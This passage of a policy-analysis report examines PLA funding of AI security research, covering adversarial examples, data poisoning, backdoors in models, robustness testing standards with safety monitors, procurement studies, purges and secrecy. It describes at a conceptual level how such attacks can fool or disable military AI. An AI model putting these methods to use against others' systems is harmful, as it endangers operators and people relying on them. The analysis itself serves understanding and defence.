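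Published papers also come disproportionately from early-stage research. New theory from the EDD's field fund is suitable for a journal, but the military may classify the test results of common technology prototypes. For example, a team might publish a new training method but not its tests on a real drone. Published papers therefore probably make military-funded work look more academic than it is.

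Papers also appear long after the research is funded. Sui and colleagues' survey appeared in print nearly 14 months after submission, and an experimental project would normally take a year or two to produce a paper to submit. Research funded under the first calls of China's 2026–2030 plan may not appear in journals until 2028.

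## Is the aim to protect China's own systems or to defeat an opponent's?

Grant notices and papers rarely give the military's reason for paying, and it could fund the same study of adversarial examples for several reasons. It may want AI that its own commanders can trust, or it may want to learn how to deceive an opponent's AI. Or its needs may be vague, and it may fund the subject mainly because scientists everywhere are working on it. PLA writers openly say they want both trustworthy AI and ways to deceive an enemy's AI. But they write about the military's needs in general, so connecting either aim to a particular CMC grant takes some guesswork.

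### Commanders who can't rely on their AI

Chinese defence experts often complain that military AI is unreliable. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET report, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020–22 and found that 59 discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Authors at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, and authors in the defence industry wrote 16. Some warned that adversarial examples could deceive neural networks, or that an enemy could contaminate training data. Others worried that the PLA might not know whether an enemy was already inside its networks.

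Some of these problems are especially serious for China. It hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI. Some authors thought data from exercises was too tame to make up for this. They also expected enemy deception to make data from a real battle hard to label. A drone's image classifier trained mainly on exercise data would receive many unfamiliar inputs in its first battle, which is a robustness problem even if nobody attacks the model.

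Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA, and notes that they may not know about its latest systems. Distrust of AI also doesn't have to lead to robustness research. An officer who distrusts a model because its reasoning is opaque would not be much reassured to learn that it resists adversarial examples. Bresnick's table of example complaints has eight about explainability, meaning whether people can understand why a model gave its answer, and only two about robustness and security, though the examples were selected and don't show how common each complaint is.

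PLA Daily, the CMC's official newspaper, has published similar warnings for years. A writer in PLA Daily (2020) listed vulnerability to poisoned data among the risks of military AI, and predicted that great powers would use unreliable systems anyway because none would risk falling behind. *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性*, published in the newspaper in November 2026, argued that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it.

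Training officers is one alternative to strengthening the model. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an April 2025 PLA Daily article about commanders who come to depend too much on technology. The proposed remedy was to add deception to simulations, so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine. This might work for a battle plan that an officer has an hour to study, but it would be much less useful for a drone that has to identify a target in a tenth of a second.

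### Does human command depend on robust AI?

PLA Daily regularly publishes promises that human commanders will keep the final say. In a War on the Rocks essay, *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) used keyword searches to count the articles that explicitly contained this promise, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, AI coverage grew from 967 articles a year to 2,513. If the number of articles containing the promise had grown only in proportion to AI coverage, there would have been about 117 in 2025, so roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from the newspaper writing more about AI.

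These articles are weaker evidence of demand for robust AI than they seem. According to Lim, PLA Daily usually argues that humans should stay in command because only they can bear the responsibility for war. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战*, which PLA Daily published on 3 December 2026, gives the same reason and adds that humans can understand complex situations. The responsibility argument would rule out handing command even to a perfectly robust model.

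A better argument for robustness is that commanders depend on AI long before they make a decision. *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, 2026), another PLA Daily article, describes algorithms that rate how reliable and timely each piece of information is, discard the clutter and give the commander a ranked selection. Zhang and Meng are enthusiastic about this division of labour, in which people judge quality and machines calculate quantity. But an enemy who could fool these algorithms would control what the commander sees, and the commander, despite keeping full authority, could order an attack on the wrong place.

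Some PLA writers would give AI more than a filtering role. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study for Japan's defence research institute, describes an expectation that AI and human officers will share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Deceiving a model can do more damage when AI makes more of the decisions.

Lim suspects that Xi is turning to AI partly because he doesn't trust his generals. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. That left the CMC with only Xi and one other member, a career discipline inspector. If Lim is right, the PLA needs dependable AI more than before, because it has fewer experienced commanders to catch a machine's mistakes. But Lim's argument depends on Xi's motives, and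 worry about corruption or loyalty would explain the purges more simply.

Xi's public remarks are too general to show whether the aim is to protect China's systems or to defeat an opponent's. At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, he called for more military use of unmanned intelligent technology and the gradual creation of an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions. A realistic test of a drone's classifier would presumably include an enemy trying to fool it, but Xi was talking about combat capabilities as a whole, and neither the English report nor Xinhua's longer Chinese one mentions robustness or deception.

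### A safety standard from the defence industry

A technical standard gives more concrete evidence that defence manufacturers want dependable AI. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, published *复杂智能系统功能安全性技术要求*, which covers the functional safety of complex intelligent systems. Functional safety means that a system's protective functions work when something goes wrong. One recommended design pairs a complicated AI model with a simple monitor that engineers can formally verify. If the model's output falls outside safe limits, the monitor blocks it and switches to a cautious backup plan.

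Nine organisations helped draft the standard. Five belong to the state shipbuilding, ordnance, electronics and aviation industries, and most of the others are parts of Beihang University, a Beijing aerospace university that does a lot of defence research. This ties the standard strongly to weapons makers but less strongly to the PLA. The stated scope doesn't mention military use, and many of the examples are civilian, such as obeying traffic rules, detecting pedestrians and stopping chatbots from producing harmful content.

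The standard is therefore evidence that China's arms makers expect to need dependable AI, though they also make civilian ships, aircraft and electronics and could have wanted the standard for those. It doesn't show that the CMC requires them to follow it or that either of the CMC's funding organs paid for the work behind it.

### Treating an opponent's AI as a target

PLA writers discuss attacks on AI, which they call "counter-AI warfare", just as openly. According to Defense One, a PLA Daily article of May 2025 divided these into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Forces can attack the data by feeding an enemy false information or by changing how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors. They can attack the algorithms with inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. To attack the computing power, they can bomb a data centre or flood the battlefield with so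 much electronic noise that the enemy's computers cannot keep up.

AI security research is useful for attacks on data and algorithms, but not for bombing a data centre. Defense One cites a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed backdoors and adversarial attacks as ways to disable an enemy's AI. So at least some PLA researchers regard these methods, which appear in the academic literature, as potential weapons.

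The PLA can also deceive AI without any of this research by using decoy guns, which armies used long before neural networks existed and which can fool people too. In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting treated the decoys as real, and Blue revealed its positions by shelling them. Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's artillery when the controllers stopped the exercise.

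Research on adversarial examples might lead to something cheaper, such as a printed tarpaulin that makes a truck look like a bus to a drone. But a commander might reasonably prefer an inflatable decoy truck, because the PLA couldn't test the tarpaulin on the enemy's classifier unless it had stolen or captured one. Its researchers would have to test it on other models and hope that the effect carried over, and the enemy could secretly retrain its classifier.

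China's rivals are interested in the same kind of attack, so the PLA would have a good defensive reason to test its models against deception even if it never planned to deceive anyone else's. An article from the US National Defense University's publisher (NDU Press, 2026) describes an accelerating competition to use analytic models in war and to defeat an opponent's. The Taiwanese navy's journal published an article on PLA wargaming that lists "Counter-AI" interference among its keywords.

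Some Chinese writers don't separate the two aims. Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), of China's National Defense University, compare drones and the systems that stop them to a spear and a shield, each driving improvements in the other. They expect contests between algorithms to become more important. Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai (2024), in *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向*, treat intelligent attack and intelligent defence as parts of one system. Neither article is specifically about adversarial examples, but a funder who thought this way might see no need to decide whether a robustness project was for attack or defence.

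### Why testing a defence also produces attacks

One measure in the functional-safety standard is the smallest alteration that changes a model's answer. A larger value means a more robust model. For the original toy truck classifier, it is just over 0.008 per pixel.

To measure this for a real network, a tester usually has to search for an alteration that works. The search gives the defender a score, but it also produces an adversarial example that someone could use to attack the model. The standard's procedure for adversarial testing works the same way. The tester decides what the attacker knows and can change, creates altered inputs with an established attack method, and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on clean inputs.

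The standard also recommends adversarial training, in which the computer creates new attacks throughout training. To test a defence against data poisoning, the standard measures the share of poisoned samples it catches, so someone has to produce poisoned samples first. If a tester plants 200 photographs of trucks with yellow squares on their roofs and the defence finds 190, the score is 95%, and an attacker can learn what to try next from the ten it missed.

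The choice of attack can reverse the result of a robustness test. Adversarial training made the toy classifier harder to fool with tiny changes to every pixel but easier to fool with a small printed pattern. A defender needs to know both results, whereas the result for the printed pattern would be enough for an attacker.

Attack and defence research diverge at some point. A defender has full access to its own model's weights, so it can test the model against stronger attacks. An attacker usually has to work without the enemy's weights, and needs an object that still fools the model in rain and from an awkward angle. Formal verification is more useful to the defender, because proving that no small alteration can fool a model doesn't help an attacker find a way to fool it. A method for making printed patterns work on unfamiliar models is more useful to an attacker, although a careful defender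 would want to test against it too.

Protecting China's own AI can also serve offensive military purposes. In 2026, Chinese researchers published a network for anti-ship missiles that is designed to stop decoys from fooling the missile's model. If it works, the missile is more likely to hit a ship.

### Following scientific fashion

The evidence that this topic was funded because it was fashionable is indirect, since grant-makers are unlikely to give that as their reason. The strongest evidence is that official aims are vague. The PLA calls bringing AI into warfare "intelligentization" (智能化). When Bresnick was writing in 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for this kind of warfare, and Bresnick described its definitions as "purposefully vague".

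In March 2026, a PLA spokesman named intelligentization as a defence spending priority for the first time, according to the state newspaper Global Times. A military expert told the newspaper that the process had only just begun. Because the term is loosely defined, making it a spending priority gives officials and researchers a reason to apply it to work they already wanted to do.

Some Chinese military thinking also starts from the technology rather than from a military problem. Bresnick notes that Liu Guozhi, the first director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Someone trying to overtake the United States might fund whatever American researchers were working on. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, published in PLA Daily in October 2026, began with Friedrich Engels's observation that new technology changes how armies fight,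 often against their commanders' wishes.

Three weeks earlier, *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms") had taken a different view in the same newspaper. It argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons didn't change war by themselves, and that a technical advantage doesn't automatically make an army better at fighting. A funder who took this seriously would want to know who was going to use a robustness method before paying for it.

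The published calls are the main evidence against the fashion explanation. A funder that specifies bandwidth, noise levels and delays has thought about its needs, even if its public doctrine is vague. The doctrine may be vague only in public, with precise requirements in classified documents. Fashion better explains small grants in basic research, where the EDD's 2017 rules gave military application only 5 of 90 points. Even there, the EDD chose the topics in advance and may have had a specific use in mind.

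### What would separate the explanations?

A paper's subject doesn't show which of these three motives was behind it, because any of them could lead to the same paper. A project's contract or records of what happened to its results would be much more informative.

| Evidence | Protecting China's AI | Deceiving an opponent's AI | Following fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required deliverable | A strengthened model that passes an attack test | Decoys, printed patterns or attack software | Academic papers |
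| Model used in tests | One that the PLA uses or plans to use | A substitute for a foreign system | A standard academic model |
| Unit that receives the result | A test centre or the unit that operates the AI | An electronic-warfare or cyber unit | None |
| What happens next | New acceptance tests for equipment | Use against an opposing force in exercises | Another grant for similar papers |

Acceptance tests are probably the best single clue to how much the PLA values robustness. If it rejected a drone because a printed pattern fooled the drone's classifier, that would show that commanders cared enough about robustness to delay a weapon. The public AI items of 2022 did not make resistance to such attacks a condition of acceptance, which is evidence against a strong demand for robustness in those projects. The swarm laboratory's 2025 guide required papers from every project, which fits the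 explanation that the research follows fashion, but it also asked for algorithms and, in one case, a working prototype.

The receiving unit alone could be a misleading guide to the aim of the research. An electronic-warfare unit might use an attack to play the enemy in an exercise and expose weaknesses in China's own drones. To tell whether the aim was defensive or offensive, an outsider would need to know whose model the unit attacked and whether the drone's developers had to fix the weaknesses it found.

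## How much money is involved, and how well is it controlled?

China's 2019 defence white paper, the published calls and the EDD's review rules don't give the amount either CMC organ spends on AI security. The white paper gives a single figure for all military equipment, about 429 billion yuan ($63 billion) in 2017. This figure combines research, testing, purchases and repairs, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of protecting AI models.

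Outside researchers have used purchase records to study the PLA's spending on AI in general. These records are a poor guide to research grants, and none of the three main studies reports what share of the spending goes to AI security.

The evidence about whether the organs' leaders were honest is firmer. Since 2024 the Communist Party has expelled two former heads of the EDD and a former director of the Science and Technology Commission. But the published accusations are brief, and only one of the three cases is explicitly about military equipment.

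### Three studies of purchase records

The oldest of the three is CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), which covers contracts from April to November 2020. It identifies 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about 1.9% of the public total, and estimates from them that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* gives the full range as $1.6–2.7 billion, based on more than 18,300 contracts.

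The estimate assumes that public contracts reflect the PLA's priorities as a whole. If AI is more common in secret purchases than in public ones, the estimate is too low. The researchers thought the true figure was probably higher, because more of the money for such a new technology goes to research and development than to finished products. That means they expected much of the missing money to be in the kind of work the two CMC organs fund.

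*Harnessed Lightning* lists the PLA's main interests as intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Another CSET study, which compares American and Chinese purchases over the same months, sorts them into seven categories, such as logistics, training, and command and control, but none is for protecting AI. A contract to defend a drone's image classifier would probably be counted under target recognition or autonomous vehicles, and be hard to separate from contracts for building such systems.

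McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, counted more recent contracts and did not try to estimate secret spending. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched with keywords, had an OpenAI language model judge each notice, and settled disagreements by hand. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

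That works out at about $268 million a year, a sixth of the lowest figure in CSET's 2021 estimate. The newer figure covers only public contracts with a stated value, so the difference doesn't mean that spending fell. The figure is also too broad in some ways, because it includes virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing.

The dataset is missing a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023, so only May to December can be compared fairly with 2024. The number of notices in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, though the study reports 16%. Their total value rose 12.5%, to $183.2 million.

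McFaul and colleagues give no share for AI security, but a few of the contracts they name are closely related to it. Beijing Jiaotong University won one to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning and build an environment for verification. McFaul and colleagues think this was probably for assessing robustness. The work is also relevant to reliable autonomy, because software that detects when its uncertainty is high could help a drone switch to a cautious backup plan.

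Tsinghua University won a contract for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues translate part of the contract's title as "AI adversarial" and suggest that the software could stress-test drone targeting. But the Chinese word they translate as "adversarial", 对抗, is ambiguous. The targets might be designed to fool a classifier, or they might be simulated enemies for a drone to fight.

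The study's initial search terms include "adversarial training" and "malicious sample", but not "adversarial example" or "robustness". The search would still find most robustness contracts through common terms such as "neural network", but someone would have to sort the notices again to estimate AI security's share.

The third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which show what the PLA asked for rather than what it bought. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. It leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work, so it excludes much of the demand for reliable autonomy.

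Probasco and colleagues report that most budgets were relatively small and that many projects had to be finished within three to six months. They give no total value. They also chose not to count requests by task or technique because some were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, which they thought could make a count misleading.

One request was for face recognition with "anti-spoofing features". This is AI security, because the system has to resist someone holding up a photograph or wearing a mask of another person's face. Another request was for recognising camouflaged people, which is a robustness problem.

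Other requests sound closer to AI security than they are. One was for a deepfake detector, with four detection models and three sets of test data. It would use AI to protect people from fake videos, rather than protect an AI model from attack. The PLA also wanted AI tools for finding "cyber backdoors", which are usually hidden ways into a computer or network, not triggers planted in a model's training data. Several requests were for jamming radio and satellite signals, not an opponent's AI.

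| Study | Records | Period | Money | Share for AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (2021) | 343 AI contracts | April–November 2020 | At least $1.6 billion a year (estimate) | Not in the main findings |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | 2023–24 | $535.5 million over two years (sum of stated values) | None, but a few relevant contracts |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests | 2023–24 | No total | None, but a few relevant requests |

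### Why purchase contracts are a poor guide to grants

A PLA unit that buys a face-recognition system wants it to work within months, while a researcher with a grant from the Technical Field Fund may have three years to explore a new method and may produce a paper. A high share of AI security in procurement therefore wouldn't imply a high share in research funding, or the reverse. The PLA might buy almost no defences against adversarial examples because the research is too immature to produce a good one.

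Universities also appear in the purchase records. McFaul and colleagues found that research institutions won 423 AI contracts with a total stated value of $43.4 million, and that the civilian universities' contracts had clear military applications and were not for basic research. The average stated value was about $161,000, which is within the range of a general or key grant from the Technical Field Fund. So neither a university recipient nor the size of an award shows whether the money is a purchase contract or a research grant.

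Values are also missing more often for research institutions' contracts (about 36%) than for companies' (just over 20%). If the contracts without values were worth the same on average as the others, they would add about $25 million to the $43.4 million. But the PLA may be more likely to withhold the values of sensitive contracts, which may also be larger.

Most of the notices came from the PLA and some from state arms companies. The study groups the money by who received it, not by which part of the PLA paid, so even a perfect count of AI security contracts would include purchases by the navy, the army and others without showing what the EDD or the Science and Technology Commission spent.

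### Why multiplying doesn't give a total

Total funding is hard to estimate by multiplying an average grant by a guessed number of projects, partly because grant sizes vary so widely. The EDD's joint fund with the Ministry of Education pays 5 million yuan for a key project, while the smallest "rapid support" grants are 200,000 yuan.

The number of projects is even less certain. The round of the Technical Field Fund that Nanchang Hangkong University described had 403 topics, almost all of them apparently restricted. If four of these, or about 1%, were about AI security, and each had one winner with a grant of 800,000 yuan, the total would be 3.2 million yuan. If 20 were about AI security, and each had three winners who received 2.5 million yuan apiece, the total would be 150 million yuan.

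The second total is about 47 times the first, and both are consistent with the public documents. The gap is this large because the second scenario has five times as many topics, three times as many winners per topic and grants about three times as large, and these differences multiply. There may also have been no relevant topics, in which case the fund spent nothing on AI security in that round.

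The total also depends on what counts as AI security. A project on keeping drones in formation when their radio link fails belongs to reliable autonomy but not to AI security, and including such projects could make the total several times larger. When adding up several years, it would also be easy to count a three-year grant more than once.

The money that published documents connect to AI security adds up to less than 6 million yuan, or under $1 million. The 2022 list, which probably came from the EDD, capped its project on training models with hidden data at 2.8 million yuan. The Technical Field Fund grant in the 2023 survey of adversarial training would have been at most 3 million yuan under the 2022 limits.

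Even this sum isn't a firm minimum, because the winner of the first project may have bid below the cap, the funder may have cancelled the project, or the second grant may have been for a different subject. The sum is small mainly because the funders publish little, so it isn't evidence of low spending.

### The 2023 appeal for reports of corruption

On 26 July 2023 the EDD, which itself runs procurement competitions, publicly asked for reports of corruption in military procurement since October 2017. It listed several kinds of misconduct, including leaking information about projects and helping particular companies to win bids.

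The period covered by the appeal began six months after the EDD issued its 2017 review rules for pre-research, so the department was running pre-research competitions during years when it suspected misconduct in its procurement. The appeal was about procurement in general, and it doesn't show that anyone rigged a research competition.

Dropping the highest and lowest marks limits the harm one dishonest reviewer can do. In the invented contest over drone image recognition, this rule excluded a hostile reviewer's mark of 40 for the private firm.

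Two hostile reviewers would have been enough to eliminate the firm. If a second reviewer had given it 40 instead of 66, the EDD would have dropped only one of the two low marks. The firm's average would have fallen from 70 to 64.8, and the state institute, with 68, would have gone to the panel meeting instead. The two reviewers would first have had to identify the firm's proposal, which is one reason leaks matter. A firm could tell a friendly reviewer to look for an unusual phrase in its proposal, or a rival could describe the firm's method to a hostile one.

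Scoring rules also can't prevent corruption that happens before the competition. An official could set a technical target that only one company's product meets. Even if anonymous reviewers then scored the proposals honestly, the EDD's rules would favour that company because they reward a close match with the guide.

Research grants are probably less tempting to misuse than weapons contracts, because each involves much less money. But hundreds of small awards are hard to supervise, and misuse of the lightly audited "rapid support" grants might not be discovered until the end of the project.

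### Two former heads of the EDD

Of the three cases, General Li Shangfu's has the clearest connection to the EDD's work. Li ran the EDD from September 2017 until 2022. The EDD didn't name him in its appeal, but the period the appeal covered began the month after he took over. He became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post that October. The Party expelled him in June 2024, and state media reported that investigators had found him guilty of taking and paying bribes and of damaging standards throughout the military equipment sector.

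Zhang Youxia led the General Armament Department and then, from 2016 to 2017, headed the EDD before Li. He later became a vice chairman of the CMC and came under investigation in January 2026 along with Liu Zhenli. China removed both generals from the state's commission on 28 August, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

On 21 September 2026 Xinhua reported that the Politburo had approved the expulsion of both generals from the Party. The CMC had already expelled them from the military, and prosecutors were to take over their cases. The announcement accuses them of forming cliques, being disloyal, and taking huge sums in return for helping people with promotions and other matters.

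It calls the total amount "especially huge" but gives no figure. It also doesn't mention bids, contracts or research, so it doesn't show whether Zhang misused money at the EDD. The charges describe the two men together and could relate to any of the posts they held.

### The fall of Zhao Xiaozhe

Zhao Xiaozhe, a former director of the Science and Technology Commission, fell from favor in the same year. On 18 August 2026 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had removed his name and biography from its online list of members. He had been a member since 2011 as a specialist in command-and-control systems.

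Zhao's predecessor, Liu Guozhi, had also disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list, according to Caixin, so the commission's first two directors both lost their places among China's most honoured scientists. But a missing name is weaker evidence than a formal charge, and Liu's removal doesn't by itself show misconduct with research money.

Zhao's case went further, with the Politburo deciding to expel Zhao from the Party. The Central Committee confirmed the decision on 29 October 2026, at the end of a four-day meeting. The committee also approved a report by the CMC's discipline inspectors on Zhao's "serious violations of discipline and law". That standard phrase can cover anything from bribery to political disloyalty, so it doesn't show whether the case involved the commission's grants.

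The meeting's main subject was Party discipline. Its communique, published by Xinhua, credits Xi's campaign with removing serious hidden dangers inside the Party, the state and the military. It also says that the 2026–2030 plan has begun well. That is a political judgement about the whole country and is not evidence that military research was on schedule.

### Has the purge held up research?

The announcements about Zhang and Zhao are about the people accused and don't describe any change in research funding. The purge may still have delayed research on AI security or moved the money elsewhere. Officials may hesitate to sign contracts when investigators are examining old ones, and new leaders may cancel their predecessors' favourite projects or send money to institutes they trust.

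Some evidence points against a complete halt. The number of public AI contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted rose by a fifth between 2023 and 2024, after the EDD appealed for reports of corruption and while the case against Li was under way. But these were purchases by units across the PLA, and grants could have slowed while purchases grew.

The two Science and Technology Commission projects that China University of Mining and Technology recorded in December 2025 are more direct evidence, since they were approved more than two years after the EDD's appeal. One was the leftover-funds project, so it is weak evidence of new funding. Both came before the investigation of Zhang and the announcements about Zhao in 2026, so they can't show whether the commission kept approving projects at the same rate afterwards.

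Even a proven delay could be due to the military's move from one five-year plan to the next in 2026, because funders often advertise fewer projects while they settle new priorities. A gap in grants that began with Zhao's fall and affected only the commission would suggest that the purge was the cause, whereas one that began at the start of the year and also affected the EDD and the civilian programmes would fit the planning cycle better.

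## What stays secret, and how far can outsiders see?

A funder can leave a research topic out of its public guide, publish the topic but withhold the detailed requirements, or publish both and never announce the winner. Chinese law gives the military wide discretion over these choices, and several rules that took effect in 2025 tightened control over military information.

### Who decides what is secret?

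China revised its state secrets law in 2024. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection then issued detailed classification rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), which took effect on 1 May 2025. Officials classify information according to lists that name each kind of secret and set its level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. The secrecy administration writes the civilian lists, alone or with other central bodies, but the CMC sets the scope of military secrets. The CMC, which sits above both funding organs, therefore also decides which facts about their research are secret.

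When a university carries out work that is already classified, it classifies any secrets the work produces. This may be why China University of Mining and Technology replaces some project titles with asterisks.

The same rules tell officials to classify as little as possible. But according to *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026), information can be a state secret in China without being labelled as one, if it could relate to national security. An administrator who posts an unmarked military call therefore takes a small risk of leaking a secret, and could probably leave it off the website without any risk.

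New measures on military information online took effect on 1 March 2025. Ten departments jointly issued the 30 articles, according to *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* (Jiang, 2025). *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* (Hope, 2025) reports that Article 14 bans sharing military secrets, defence-industry secrets and unpublished information online. The ban on unpublished information could matter most for research calls, because it might cover an unclassified guide that a funder sent only to universities. The Technical Field Fund seems to have distributed its "public" topics this way.

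Hope attributes the measures partly to fear of foreign analysts who use open sources. In December 2024 the Ministry of State Security warned that some organisations were publishing information without a proper secrecy review, so some of the documents outsiders rely on may have been posted by mistake.

New regulations on military research awards followed on 1 July 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on awarding military scientific research* (2025), they strengthen oversight of confidentiality. Lists of prizewinners may therefore become even less informative.

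### Who gets to read a classified topic?

To bid for a classified topic, an organisation needs a secrecy qualification, an official certificate that it can handle classified work. Under the EDD's 2017 rules, officials reject a bid if the certificate doesn't cover the project's level of secrecy or if its photocopy lacks the organisation's seal. The EDD announces the successful candidates through the same channel it uses for the guide, so outsiders who can't see a classified topic presumably can't see who won it either. Reviewers promise not to reveal scores or discussions, and the EDD archives the whole file.

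Even an unclassified notice may leave out important details. In 2022 an unnamed PLA unit gave bidders the full task description for its test instruments only at a meeting to discuss its needs. A July 2025 notice on the National University of Defense Technology's website was for graduate admissions and course management software. The winning supplier would receive the detailed development standards only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

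Both notices were for purchases, not research. The second was for course-selection software, which suggests that confidentiality alone is weak evidence that a project is sensitive.

Secrecy can deprive the military of useful expertise. A start-up that is good at finding backdoors in AI models can't bid for a classified topic on backdoors without the certificate, and may never learn that the topic exists.

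### What do the gaps in the 2022 list prove?

All 66 items on the 2022 list of public topics, which probably came from the EDD, are marked unclassified. The winners of the first seven, which include the soldiers' earpiece and the software that turns drone video into text, must each help the lead organisation of project 31511060401 test the parts together, but that project isn't on the list.

The list therefore shows that its issuer planned at least one related project that it left out. The missing project is probably a system that helps soldiers and command posts receive and display information, judging by the seven parts, which have a combined cap of 23.2 million yuan. The public item doesn't require a test of whether an enemy can deceive the drone software, and the missing project could include one. The project could equally be ordinary engineering, and the issuer may have announced it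 elsewhere without classifying it.

Other numbers are missing too. The digits seem to run from a broad area to an individual topic, with the last two as a serial number. After 31511080101, a project on secure computing, the next public number is 31511080305. The missing numbers could include a project on protecting AI models, which would fit there because the three public items in that part of the list are all about computer security.

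The gaps in the numbering can't be turned into a count of secret projects. The 66 items fall into 35 runs that share their first nine digits. If every run began at 01, a total of 86 numbers would be missing below the highest public number in each run. That would not establish that 86 of 152 topics, or 57%, were secret.

But 81 of the 86 missing numbers come before the first public number in their run, and only five fall between public ones. One run of sensor topics, for example, starts at 07 and continues through 08, 09 and 10. If secret topics were scattered among the public ones, more of the missing numbers should fall between them. The issuer may have used the low numbers in 2021, the first year of the five-year plan, and continued the sequence in 2022. Or it may number classified topics first. Some of the missing numbers may also belong to cancelled topics.

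The figure of 86 isn't a maximum either. A secret topic numbered after the last public one in its run would leave no visible gap, and neither would an entirely secret run. Project 31511060401 is better evidence than any of these gaps because seven public items refer to it.

### Closed websites and vanished notices

Chinese websites in general have become harder to read from abroad since the military opened its procurement website, weain.mil.cn, in 2015. Brussee tested all 13,508 official government websites through internet connections in 14 countries and found more than half inaccessible from abroad. About 10% of the sites deliberately blocked foreign visitors. Slow or fragmented networks caused most of the other failures.

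The study shows that a failed connection is weak evidence of deliberate secrecy. It was about government websites, though, so it doesn't show whether foreigners can open weain.mil.cn or a university's research pages.

According to Brussee, China's cabinet told officials in 2022 to prevent leaks in which individually harmless documents could reveal a secret when combined. Tracing a military grant from a numbered guide to a university register and then to a paper's funding note is this sort of combination. Foreign access to CNKI, an important Chinese academic database, was also cut in 2022–23. The Federation of American Scientists lists such restrictions among the reasons reliable data on China's missile forces has become harder to obtain.

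The disappearance of purchase notices is better documented than that of research calls. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA requests they studied are no longer online, and they withhold references to individual documents because the material is sensitive. Other researchers therefore can't easily check the translations, which is a particular problem with ambiguous words such as 对抗.

A lot of material evidently remains in private collections. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) reports that analysts examined thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from the previous three years.

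There is no comparable record of how often universities remove military research calls. A page may be missing because a censor objected, but research offices also delete expired calls and redesign their websites. Pages that remain online may also be incomplete. Brussee writes that after a 2022 UN report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, the authorities withdrew several of the sources and later restored them without the sensitive parts.

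These changes make it risky to compare calls over time. If universities post fewer military topics on AI in 2027 than in 2022, the reason could be less funding or more caution about publishing.

### What outsiders don't see

Many of the missing records exist. Tsinghua University (2025) requires its archive to keep guides, approvals, original contracts, acceptance certificates, yearly project lists and payment tables for its defence research. Companion rules for projects that the military assigns to the university add feasibility studies and review documents. Someone with access to these records could probably follow a grant from the first call to the final inspection. The rules don't mention AI security, so they don't show that Tsinghua has any grants for it.

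Without the award lists, outsiders usually can't tell who won a topic or whether anyone did. They also can't see which topics officials considered and rejected. If no public call mentions adversarial examples, perhaps nobody suggested the subject, or perhaps the EDD turned it down. These explanations would imply very different attitudes to the problem.

The missing test results matter even more for judging what the military has gained. A successful trial still wouldn't show that the forces had adopted a method, and the university that invented it might never find out whether they had.

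The military can also do research entirely in its own institutes. This work needs no public guide, outside bidder or published paper, so even a complete set of university records would leave it out.

### Two opposite mistakes

The public documents aren't typical of everything the PLA buys. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among the documents they studied, although the PLA obviously buys such systems. McFaul and colleagues warn that the public contracts they studied aren't representative and almost certainly understate the military's AI purchases. They add that a company that performs well on a public contract may later win work by invitation or without competition, which outsiders wouldn't see.

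Only 19 of the 403 topics in the Technical Field Fund's 2022 round were in the public class, so a lack of AI security topics among them would not show that the fund ignored the subject. Suppose that 20 of the 403 were about AI security and that officials chose the public ones at random. The chance that none of the 19 public topics would be about AI security is roughly (1 − 20/403)<sup>19</sup>, or about 38%. (The exact figure is slightly lower because officials can't choose the same topic twice.)

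Officials don't choose at random what to make public, and the direction of the bias is uncertain. They may hide work on AI security because it reveals weaknesses in their own systems. But they may also advertise AI topics more than others because so much of the expertise is in private companies.

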